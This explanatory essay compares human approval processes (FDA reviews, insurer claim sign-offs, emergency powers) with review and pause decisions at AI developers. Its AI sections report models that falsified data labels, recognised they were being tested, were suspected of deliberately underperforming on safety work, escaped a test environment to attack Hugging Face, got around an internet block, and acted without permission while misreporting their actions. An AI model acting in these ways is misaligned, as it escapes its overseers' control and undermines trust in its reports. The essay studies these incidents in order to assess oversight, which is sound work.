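Under the national priority vouchers it announced in June 2025, the FDA aims to review some companies' applications within one or two months of receiving the final part, instead of its usual 10 to 12. Companies submit their manufacturing data and draft label at least 60 days earlier, so some of the work takes place before that period begins. A company can qualify by agreeing to lower prices or move production to the United States. The second batch of awards brought the number of recipients to 15.

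Disputes began almost at once. In March, Eglovitch (2026) reported in *This Week at FDA* that the agency was inviting public comment amid questions about the commissioner's claims of speed. A member of Congress called the programme "shrouded in secrecy", and BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* describes companies trying to work out how the agency chooses recipients. In a June letter, the consumer group CSPI (2026) objected that the timetable endangers consumers and that politics influences who gets a voucher.

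The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* page states that review teams develop independent recommendations and discuss them with a council of experts, and that the centre responsible for the product makes the decision. However, experts quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s New Voucher Program Hints at Broader Policy Agenda, Making Many Uncomfortable* worry about interference from the agency's senior leaders. Reviewers could keep the formal right to refuse a product but find it difficult to use that right when their own leaders have named the product a national priority.

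It is too early to tell whether the vouchers have made drugs less safe. The oldest approvals are barely a year old, and the warnings in Carpenter's data could take years to appear. The FDA was still adding to the list of approvals in July 2026, and the list also can't show what the same reviewers would have decided with more time.

Some of the time saved may come from shorter waits rather than hurried reading. In the earlier example of a board that receives 9 cases a week and can decide 10, the average case takes a week, most of it spent waiting. An urgent case that went straight to the front would take about one day and get just as much attention, while the other cases would wait slightly longer. This works only if urgent cases are rare, because if every case has priority, none of them gains anything.

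Ethics committees reviewed urgent trials quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. The RECOVERY trial, which tested treatments on hospital patients in Britain, went from a first draft of its plan to its first patient in nine days in March 2020, including ethics approval. British rules normally allow a committee up to 60 days to give its opinion on a drug trial, so this approval took at least 51 days less than the maximum. Three months later, the trial showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Health authorities also held back many unrelated studies, which freed reviewers and hospital staff for the urgent ones.

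RECOVERY was unusually well designed, so it provides little evidence of how committees handled weaker proposals. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the FDA reported in 2021 that only about 5 per cent of the treatment groups in COVID-19 drug trials worldwide were both randomised and large enough to give a reliable answer. Ethics committees approved many trials that fell short of this standard, although they are supposed to ask whether a study can answer its question so that patients don't take risks for nothing.

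Fast review may not have been the reason, however. Small, uninformative trials were common before the pandemic, and there is no figure from slower reviews to compare with the 5 per cent. Committees also considered each trial separately, so a small hospital study could look reasonable to its own committee even though a hundred similar ones were competing for the same patients. More time per application would not have solved that problem, and a board that received its advisers' recommendations one at a time could make the same mistake.

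### Decisions in 1.2 seconds

Cigna, an American health insurer, shows how brief review can become while the formal procedure stays in place. Its doctors were responsible for signing off refusals to pay for treatment on medical grounds. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica in 2023 that a computer system compared each claim with a list of accepted treatments for the diagnosis, and that doctors then signed the resulting refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, all the decisions would have taken about 100 hours.

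Cigna disputed the report. It said the system handled simple, inexpensive claims and ran only after patients had been treated, so nobody went without care because of it. If the computer was correctly applying a sensible rule, having a doctor read each file would have added little. But a doctor would then have needed to judge the rule itself, and the 300,000 signatures were not evidence that anyone had done so.

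The Cigna doctors also differ from the tired reviewers in experiments on approval fatigue. A tired reviewer may still notice something odd, but nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the volume of cases and the batch process determined the outcome in advance. A board could check for this problem by dividing its members' working hours by the number of approvals they gave, without having to judge any of the recommendations.

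### How a board of lay ratifiers would differ

In nearly all these cases the reviewers know at least as much about the subject as the people or systems they review. FDA staff include doctors and statisticians who can reanalyse a company's trial data. The reviewers at He's software company were programmers, and Cigna's doctors had more medical training than the computer's rule required. Their reviews became less thorough because they ran out of time, not because they couldn't understand the material. A board of lay ratifiers would lack both time and expertise, so the records probably understate the difficulty of its task.

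The records also leave out most of what a good reviewer prevents. Carpenter could count the approved drugs that later proved dangerous, but nobody can count the people a rejected drug would have harmed, because they never took it. Companies also abandon weak drugs before applying because they know the FDA is likely to refuse them. An approval step can therefore improve proposals even if it rarely rejects one, so knowing that a board approved 98 per cent of recommendations would not tell us whether it was a strong check or no check at all.

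Competition is the other large difference. Every company that wants to sell a drug in the United States waits for the same regulator, so a ten-month review delays its rivals as well. In Gan's terms, this is delay under a common rule, where even a small improvement in safety is worth a month's delay. Drug companies have operated under such reviews for decades, but this is little evidence about whether an AI project could do so while a rival skipped review.

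Software firms come closer to that situation, because no regulator requires their competitors to have a person read every change. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests reviewed with comments fell from 39 to 21 per cent within ten months of the demand for more output. Most of those changes were probably low-risk, and the company could undo a bad one within hours, so it had less reason to resist pressure to loosen review than a board overseeing enhanced advisers would. The share fell without anyone abolishing review. Reviewers kept approving changes, and the number of merged pull requests, which the company used to measure success, went up.

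## Cases from AI developers: waivers, shortened reviews and pauses

AI developers review their models while competing directly with each other, and the people who approve a model tend to know less about it than those who built it. At OpenAI, staff measure what a new model can do and report to senior colleagues on the Safety Advisory Group. This group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the leadership. Outside evaluators test some models before release, but the company decides what to do about their findings.

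Lay ratifiers would face a wider gap in understanding than directors at an AI company do. A director can ask a researcher to explain a result and expect to follow the answer, but a lay ratifier may not be able to follow an enhanced adviser's explanation. On the other hand, the leaders who make the final decision at an AI company also run the business, so they have more reason to hurry than an independent board would.

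### Waivers written in advance

In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself a way to relax its safety rules if a competitor did without them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models with dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. If another developer builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it may make the change only if it:

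- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's reason is that its safeguards prevent less harm once an unprotected model is available elsewhere. Someone planning a cyberattack, for example, would use the other model. Fortune (2025) named Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, among the clause's critics. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez (2026) paraphrases the clause as a rule that OpenAI might have to cut corners if someone else does, which leaves out its fairly strict conditions. She also objects more broadly that each company sets its own limits, evaluates its own models and can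 change the limits whenever it likes, and this objection is harder to answer.

If two companies both followed this clause, the third condition would stop them from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other, since neither could drop below the other. But either could still lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer without such a rule. OpenAI's clause also sets no date for restoring the stricter safeguards, a common problem with emergency laws.

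A rival's conduct can affect a release even if nobody invokes the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. An unsafe release elsewhere could therefore make an ordinary approval easier. OpenAI would not have to announce an adjustment in that case, although it promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

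Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told *Time* that he worried about danger building up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

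Anthropic's new condition resembles the result in Roussel and colleagues' model, where a project can pause if it is ahead but often can't if it is behind. A project that adopted this condition and then lost its lead while waiting for its board would no longer be obliged to stop, however dangerous its models had become.

### Days and weeks of testing

A company can also keep its rules and spend less time applying them. These are some publicly reported testing periods:

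| Model and release date | Who tested it | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside testers | Up to six months |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's own staff | One week |
| o3, April 2025 | Some outside testers | Less than a week |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Four weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | Three days |

The GPT-4o figure comes from the Washington Post, which reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date. A company representative told the paper that a week had been enough to complete the tests. The Financial Times reported the GPT-4 and o3 figures in April 2025. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months of testing, so a one-week review would probably have missed them. Later testers, however, already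 knew what to look for.

The Decoder noted that OpenAI revised its framework shortly after these reports of shorter reviews. In the revision, OpenAI says that more frequent releases call for automated tests that can keep up, along with slower "deep dives" to check that the automated tests work. This is a reasonable way to review more releases if somebody has already thought to test for the dangers involved.

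The table is not evidence of a steady decline, because the testers had different tasks. METR spent its four weeks on whether GPT-5 could cause a few catastrophic scenarios and did not assess its alignment. Access also varies, from none before release to more than 20 working days. Longer tests take up the developer's staff time and can disrupt its release schedule, and people would make the same complaint about an approval board.

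### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, it had announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was its first at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI has to halt development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI first published what those safeguards had to cover in *Path to Astra*, which also declared Astra's sufficient. The company may have settled the standard internally some time before.

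Critics objected mainly to the evidence about alignment. Rodriguez claims that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, supports a narrower claim. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, spent three days looking for deception and sabotage in six test environments, and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. In one task Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. But in about 41 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting, and 51 per cent at the highest, Astra wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment. Its published summary did not advise against release.

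Apollo gave two reasons for this conclusion: the model was aware of being tested, and time was limited. Transformer, an AI newsletter that called the launch irresponsible, quotes only the first. A four-week review, like METR's of GPT-5, would have delayed the release by up to 25 days. It would have given Apollo more time, but not necessarily solved the problem of the model's awareness of being tested. In an earlier publication, Apollo Research (2026) warned that this awareness undermines evaluations in general, and that more capable models will probably be better at hiding it. A board that asked for another month in such a case might therefore learn very little.

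OpenAI justified the release mostly by comparing Astra with Sol. In a test based on the hardest problems from a hacking evaluation, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did, but said it was confident about deploying Astra because the model adhered more closely to safety restrictions. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

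The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Astra carried out simulated attacks on outside software in 60 of 499 runs where the instructions left internet access unclear, and in 2 of 500 where they ruled it out more explicitly. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in a comparison AISI published on 28 September, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, Astra completed such attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs and Sol in 6.3 per cent. Astra, the newer model, therefore did worse on at least one measure in outside testing, although it often suspected that the environment was simulated and might behave differently in a real one.

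Some of the strongest doubts came from people who understood the model well. Transformer quotes two OpenAI researchers. One was "deeply worried" about the decline in readable reasoning, and the other suspected that Astra was deliberately underperforming on safety work. Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate an earlier incident at OpenAI, thought that a fall from a high rate of misbehaviour to almost zero suggested fixes for specific problems rather than for their underlying cause.

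A comparison with Sol could justify the release if customers would otherwise have used Sol for the same work. It is a much weaker justification for widely releasing a model that is more capable of cyberattacks. Before approving that, an approver would want to know how Astra behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and nobody had a reliable way to find out. Because of this gap, OpenAI added monitoring and restricted the most advanced cyber capabilities, but it still went ahead with the release. A stricter board could have refused until the evidence improved, but it would not have known how long that would take.

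### Two companies pause at once

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that OpenAI had intentionally left safeguards off during the test, and that Anthropic's Claude models had hacked three companies during separate tests. Both companies then stopped part of their training. The incidents also show that a model can do harm while it awaits approval, during the evaluations that are supposed to inform the decision.

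OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened its security, then resumed smaller-scale work. It kept larger runs for future versions of Astra on hold longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August. If that run stopped when OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July, the pause lasted 39 days. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

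Public results from before and after the pauses give some idea of how much the pauses set developers back against competitors. These results come from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models must work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles, and an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 scores 30% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Late July to 28 August | OpenAI and Anthropic each pause some of their training |
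| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra scores 63% on ARC-AGI-3 under like-for-like conditions |
| 7 September | Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tie for first on the index with 53 |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, which goes on to lead the index with 58 |
| 25 September | OpenAI discloses a second, wider pause |
| 28 September | The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |

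OpenAI looked stronger after its first pause than before it, but September's scores are too early to measure any loss from the delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* describes the company's claims at Astra's launch. Astra had been through most of its development before the pause, and the run that OpenAI held longest was for later versions, so any loss would show up in models that come after Astra.

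The overlap with Anthropic's pause makes the comparison even less informative. If one company stops for two weeks and the other for three, the first gains a week on the second, though both lose time against everyone else. Neither company has published enough to show how much of its research stopped, or whether that work was on the critical path. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's releases had fallen behind the pace of rivals and of open-weight models, which anyone can download. That is one analyst's impression, and a slower release schedule could have causes other than a pause.

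Capability rankings also leave out commercial losses. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press report, mentions that OpenAI has put off going public this year while it continues its safety work. Mills (2026) describes the opposite pressure in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*: investors expect better and better models, and the industry will spend more than $7 trillion on expansion over five years. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepts that monitoring and formal safety arguments slow development and says they are well worth the delay. OpenAI's two pauses make his statement more credible, but both followed embarrassing failures, when not pausing might have been worse for business too.

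### The second pause and a model that failed review

On 20 September an OpenAI research model got around a block on internet access during training and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. That is quick compared with how long any board takes to decide, but an AI system can do a lot in that time.

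OpenAI then suspended other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had further safeguards. This September pause was more thorough than the one in August. In the calculations based on Gan's model, a very late halt reduced the danger only if the project also switched off its newest system. OpenAI came close to doing that inside the company, but customers could presumably still use the released version of Astra.

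OpenAI had planned an October release for GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not the model in that incident. Mint reports that in internal tests the model sometimes went ahead without permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and failed to report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The company had also been trying to make its models more persistent with difficult tasks, which makes them more useful but can make them more likely to push past limits.

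This is the clearest case here of a reviewer with real authority. OpenAI did not release the model, even though it was an improvement in some areas and Anthropic had just taken first place on a public index. The September pause probably did not cause OpenAI to lose first place, since Anthropic released Opus 5.5 only two days after the incident that led to the pause. If GPT-6.1 would have regained the lead, OpenAI gave that up by refusing to release it, and a faster board would have made the same decision with the same effect on the rankings. However, the reviewers were OpenAI's own specialists, and their tests could detect the defects. A lay board would have had a harder time with a model that behaved perfectly whenever it noticed a test.

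### Where research still waits for people

Rodriguez estimates that a company that pauses for a month today gives its competitors about a month, and expects the loss to grow once AI systems do all the research. Suppose a rival, at its current speed, would need six months to reach the point a project has reached now. If the rival's research becomes three times as fast, it would need only two months. A one-month pause would then use up half the project's lead instead of a sixth, and a six-week approval would use up three quarters instead of a quarter.

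How soon this could happen depends on how much AI research still needs people, and the available figures come from the companies themselves:

- OpenAI says its agents do about three days of work for every day that its human researchers do, as Rodriguez reports.
- OpenAI also said in September that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. More than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).
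- Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It used its own models to make these ratings.

None of these measures how much faster research has become. Three days of agent work may achieve less than a good researcher does in one, and an intervention could be a brief correction or a complete change of plan. If Claude finished its 26 per cent instantly and people did the other 74 per cent at their old speed, Amdahl's law implies that the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. This is a rough estimate. The actual figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work it does not lead, or lower, because people still have to supervise the work it does lead.

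If every leading developer still depends on people to choose problems and rescue failing tasks, a project with an approval board is competing against rivals that also wait for people. Some approvals could take place during discussions researchers already have. These advantages would shrink as people did a smaller share of the work. If people eventually did nothing except approve, every hour of approval would delay the project by an hour, and approval would be an obvious step for a company in a hurry to remove.

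### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force and does not limit how fast the companies may develop AI.

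If all six companies had to satisfy a similar committee, each would lose less ground to the others by waiting, as drug companies do when they share a regulator. But the committees wouldn't have to take equally long, so a company whose committee met for an afternoon would gain on one whose committee took six weeks. Developers outside the agreement would gain on both. In Gan's model, more safety work reduces the danger far less when the labs can keep racing than when a common rule also sets their pace.

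Two weeks before the signing, several of the same executives had called for slower development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. He also proposed giving outside evaluators ongoing access inside the companies, and Altman agreed to match Anthropic's commitment. Trump has repeatedly said he will not slow AI down.

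In The Times of Israel, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said of the companies' earlier promises that independent audits would remain voluntary and under company control until the measures were firm and public. The same doubt applies to the Accord's auditors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to coordination on speed because a few powerful companies from one country would be writing the rules for everyone else. A common pace would make approval much less of a competitive disadvantage for each company, but it would also give the companies that set it some power to hold back competitors.

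## Emergency exceptions: which become permanent and which end

OpenAI's waiver clause does not say when the stricter safeguards would return. Governments have been making exceptions to their own approval rules for much longer, often with end dates, so their records show how often those dates hold. Bradley (2013) describes a common worry that governments may use a perceived emergency to ratchet up their power, and that the precedent may then distort the law in normal times. Some exceptions became permanent in this way, but others ended on time or early.

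### American emergencies, one year at a time

In 1973 a Senate investigation found four national emergencies still in force, the oldest dating from the banking crisis of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains that, under the Act, a president who declares an emergency must name the laws they will use, and the emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. The notice can be brief. The 2024 renewal of the emergency over the attacks of 11 September 2001, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*, gives the reason that "the terrorist threat continues".

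The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. Of these, 47 were clearly in force, six had an unclear status and 38 had ended, a few only because nobody renewed them. Of the 56 declared more than ten years earlier, 34 (61 per cent) lasted at least ten years. That is about the share to expect if each emergency had a 95 per cent chance of surviving each year.

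President Carter declared the oldest surviving emergency in November 1979, after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage. Iran freed the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency (Little, 2025). The latest renewal on the Brennan Center's list is from November 2025. The usual explanation is that relations with Iran have not returned to normal, which could remain true for decades more.

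An emergency can outlast the measures it began with. In 2014 President Obama ended the original provisions of a 2003 emergency that protected Iraqi funds, but he left the emergency in place, and President Trump renewed it in May 2026. An end date can also help create an emergency. Presidents issued six of the declarations on the list, each titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations", because the law behind those regulations kept expiring before Congress renewed it.

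These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Most of the surviving emergencies are the legal basis for sanctions on foreign governments, companies and individuals, and Congress often supports the sanctions. A long-lived emergency may therefore reflect lasting agreement on a policy, although the law was meant for urgent threats. But at least six of the 38 emergencies that ended were replaced by another with much the same scope.

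### Temporary terrorism laws in Britain and France

In November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. It let police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and let ministers exclude people from Great Britain. The Act would expire after six months unless Parliament renewed it. Parliament renewed it, then passed new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989 that also needed regular renewal.

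In 2000 Parliament replaced these laws with the Terrorism Act, which has no expiry date. By then the main paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland had declared ceasefires, and ministers relied more heavily on the threat from international terrorism to justify the powers. But ministers had let the exclusion power lapse in 1998, and the 2000 Act required a judge rather than a minister to approve detention beyond 48 hours.

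France declared a state of emergency in November 2015, after attackers killed 130 people in and around Paris. The government could maintain it for only 12 days without a vote in parliament. Parliament extended it six times, until 1 November 2017. Two days before it ended, a new law gave the authorities milder versions of the main emergency powers. They could set up security zones, close places of worship, restrict the movements of suspects and search homes, though searches now required a judge's approval. Those powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but parliament extended them by seven months and then made them permanent.

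### Permission to use nuclear weapons

During the Cold War, American presidents gave the military advance permission to use nuclear weapons in some emergencies, because a rival might act before anyone could get approval. The same reason would apply in an AI race. Normally only the president could order the use of nuclear weapons, but a surprise attack might kill the president or cut off communications. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) traces this exception, which historians call predelegation. In 1956, President Eisenhower authorised air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against attacking bombers. In late 1959, he approved broader instructions for a few top commanders.

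Eisenhower tried to keep the exception narrow. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr 2001) describes how Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the wording so that nobody would assume the authority through accident or misinformation. The authority was to last only until a commander could reach the president or a successor. After an attack on the United States or its forces abroad, commanders had to make every effort to consult first, as far as that was consistent with preserving their command. They were not to pass the authority down without the president's approval. A 1957 draft, described in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, also required a proportionate response and an immediate report to the president.

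These limits did not fully hold. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific, later wrote that the commander there had passed similar authority to his own subordinates. The commander's headquarters lost contact with Washington for part of nearly every day, so one of the conditions for acting alone was often met.

The exception also continued after Eisenhower left office. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, an aide to the new president, John F. Kennedy, warned that a subordinate who could not reach the president might start a nuclear war. Kennedy left the instructions in place through the Berlin and Cuban crises. In 1963 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, concluded that predelegation was not in the American interest, because a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an attack. A year later, McNamara recommended that President Johnson approve updated instructions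 that were basically the same. According to the National Security Archive, research by Bruce Blair indicates that predelegation continued until at least the late 1980s. In 1998 unnamed sources said some elements still existed, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*.

Keeping the exception may have been justified. If nobody else could have ordered retaliation, an enemy would have had more reason to strike Washington first, and that danger lasted as long as the Cold War. No commander is known to have used the authority, but the conditions for using it never fully arose, so the lack of any disaster is little evidence of how dangerous it was.

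### Powers that ended

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 let American investigators demand business records in terrorism cases. It was one of 16 surveillance powers in the Act that were due to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent and gave the other two, including section 215, a new end date. Congress later renewed section 215 several more times.

In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Section 215 to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. A government oversight board reported that it could not find one case where the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, and by 2019 the NSA had abandoned its narrower replacement. Section 215 expired in March 2020 while the two houses of Congress disagreed about reforms. When a compromise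 seemed close that May, President Trump threatened a veto. Investigators could still use Section 215 in cases already open, and an older, narrower law came back into force for new ones.

Pandemic powers ended more readily. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 had a two-year limit. By the government's count, 20 of the Act's 40 temporary provisions outside devolved matters ended early, and another 16 ended on time. The last four, which included video hearings in court, continued for a few months while permanent replacements took effect. In the United States, Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, about a month before President Biden had planned to. No other emergency on the Brennan Center's list was ended by Congress. The 2009 swine flu emergency lapsed without being renewed.

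After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, President Bush suspended wage rules for federal construction work in the affected area. He restored them after eight weeks. Trade unions and some members of his own party had objected, and the House would soon have had to vote on the suspension.

In 2006 Britain raised the limit on detaining terrorism suspects without charge from 14 days to 28, subject to annual renewal. A new government let the increase lapse in January 2011. This reversed only the latest extension, and the 14-day limit was still twice that of 1974.

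### What separated them

| Exception | What would show that the need had passed | Who could keep it going | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran emergency, 1979 | Normal relations with Iran | The president | In force after 46 years |
| British terrorism powers, 1974 | No serious threat of terrorism | A majority in Parliament | Permanent law in 2000 |
| French state of emergency, 2015 | No serious threat of terrorism | A majority in parliament | Main powers permanent, in milder form, by 2021 |
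| Nuclear predelegation, 1959 | No danger of a surprise attack | The president, in secret | Lasted at least until the late 1980s |
| Section 215, 2001 | No serious threat of terrorism | Both houses and the president | Lapsed in 2020 |
| Coronavirus Act, 2020 | Fewer deaths and hospital admissions | Ministers and Parliament | 36 of 40 provisions gone within two years |
| Katrina wage rules, 2005 | Recovery from the storm | The president | Ended after eight weeks |

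The exceptions for a hurricane or an epidemic ended when the event was over or people had learned to live with it, which the public could see for themselves. The exceptions aimed at an adversary lasted longer, because the absence of an attack could mean either that the danger had passed or that the emergency powers were working.

Section 215 differs from the other cases because the power lapsed while the threat of terrorism remained. Keeping it required three parties to agree, and they didn't. There was also evidence that its main use had achieved little, and the agency that used it most had lost interest. By contrast, one person can prolong the Iran emergency with a short notice.

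Seven cases, chosen partly because they are well known, can't establish a general rule, and systematic figures on renewals are scarce. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney compared 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democratic institutions were 75 per cent more likely to erode during a state of emergency. Some of that difference could be because emergencies occur in countries whose institutions are already under strain.

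End dates can also make exceptions easier to adopt. Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel's study of bills in the US Congress of 2007 and 2008 suggests that adding a sunset clause made a bill more likely to pass. This may be good for a bill that people would otherwise reject out of excessive caution. But legislators who accept a power because it will expire may later see it made permanent, as most of the 16 surveillance powers were.

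### How an exception outlives its reason

The simplest reason exceptions become permanent is that continuing one can take less effort than ending it. The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's agreement. The Supreme Court found this kind of arrangement unconstitutional in 1983, so Congress now needs a two-thirds majority to override a president's veto (Diamond, 2026, *One Emergency After Another*). In 2019 both houses voted to end an emergency at the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed the resolution and they could not override him (The Preamble, *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*). Missing a renewal deadline may not end an emergency either. The Brennan Center notes that a 1995 emergency used for sanctions on Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late, but it has continued since.

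Officials also risk more blame for ending an emergency power than for renewing it. Suppose the chance of an attack is 10 per cent each year with or without the power. An official who ends it has a 10 per cent chance of being blamed for an attack in the following year, while an official who renews it has almost none. On 14 July 2016 President Hollande announced that France's state of emergency would end later that month. That evening an attacker drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and Hollande reversed his decision within hours. The state of emergency was still in force and had not prevented the attack, but ending it had become politically almost impossible.

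People can also gain a stake in keeping a temporary measure. The American tax credit for research began in 1981 with an end date. Congress extended it 16 times and made it permanent in 2015. By then, companies had planned their research budgets around it for decades. The credit was not an emergency measure, but people can come to depend on emergency powers in the same way. Officials build programmes around a power, and ending it means closing offices or rewriting contracts. Sometimes this dependence is a good reason to keep the power, because withdrawing it abruptly would do more harm than keeping it.

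The person who gains power from an emergency often also decides whether there is one. Supreme Court justice Robert Jackson warned in 1952 that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". American courts often treat the declaration as a political question that they should not review. Diamond, a critic of President Trump's use of emergency powers, adds that nearly 100 of them require little more than a declaration. Diamond points to the national energy emergency of January 2025. It rested on a claim that the country lacked energy, while the administration was blocking wind power. Trump renewed it a year later without further explanation.

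Courts have recently become less deferential to presidents' use of emergency powers. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the president impose tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used them to tax imports from almost every country. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress must clearly authorise such a large transfer of power, even in emergency laws. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, though six agreed on the result. Diamond reports that five lower courts blocked an attempt to halt offshore wind construction on national security grounds, and that a judge stopped a deployment of the National Guard in Oregon.

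The tariff ruling limited the powers that come with an emergency but did not end the emergency. Trump withdrew the tariffs on the day of the decision, then renewed the trade-deficit emergency a month later. The first tariffs had been in force for about a year when the Court ruled. Elena Chachko of Berkeley Law School, in WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*, argues that using an old power in new ways invites new limits on it. This check works if the misuse is visible, someone has standing to sue, and the harm can wait for a judgment.

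### The case against a ratchet

Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, reject the idea that emergency powers generally ratchet upwards, with each crisis permanently reducing liberty. The courts and Congress restored the right to challenge detention after the Civil War, and the government closed its internment camps for Japanese Americans after the Second World War. Protection of free speech is far stronger now than it was in 1918.

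Posner and Vermeule also ask what mechanism would keep a ratchet from turning back. If officials can expand a power when danger rises, it is unclear why they or their successors could not reduce it when the danger falls. People may get used to strict security, but they may also resent it more over time. Inertia can also protect liberties. A right that courts establish in peacetime may survive into the next crisis, which would be a ratchet in the opposite direction.

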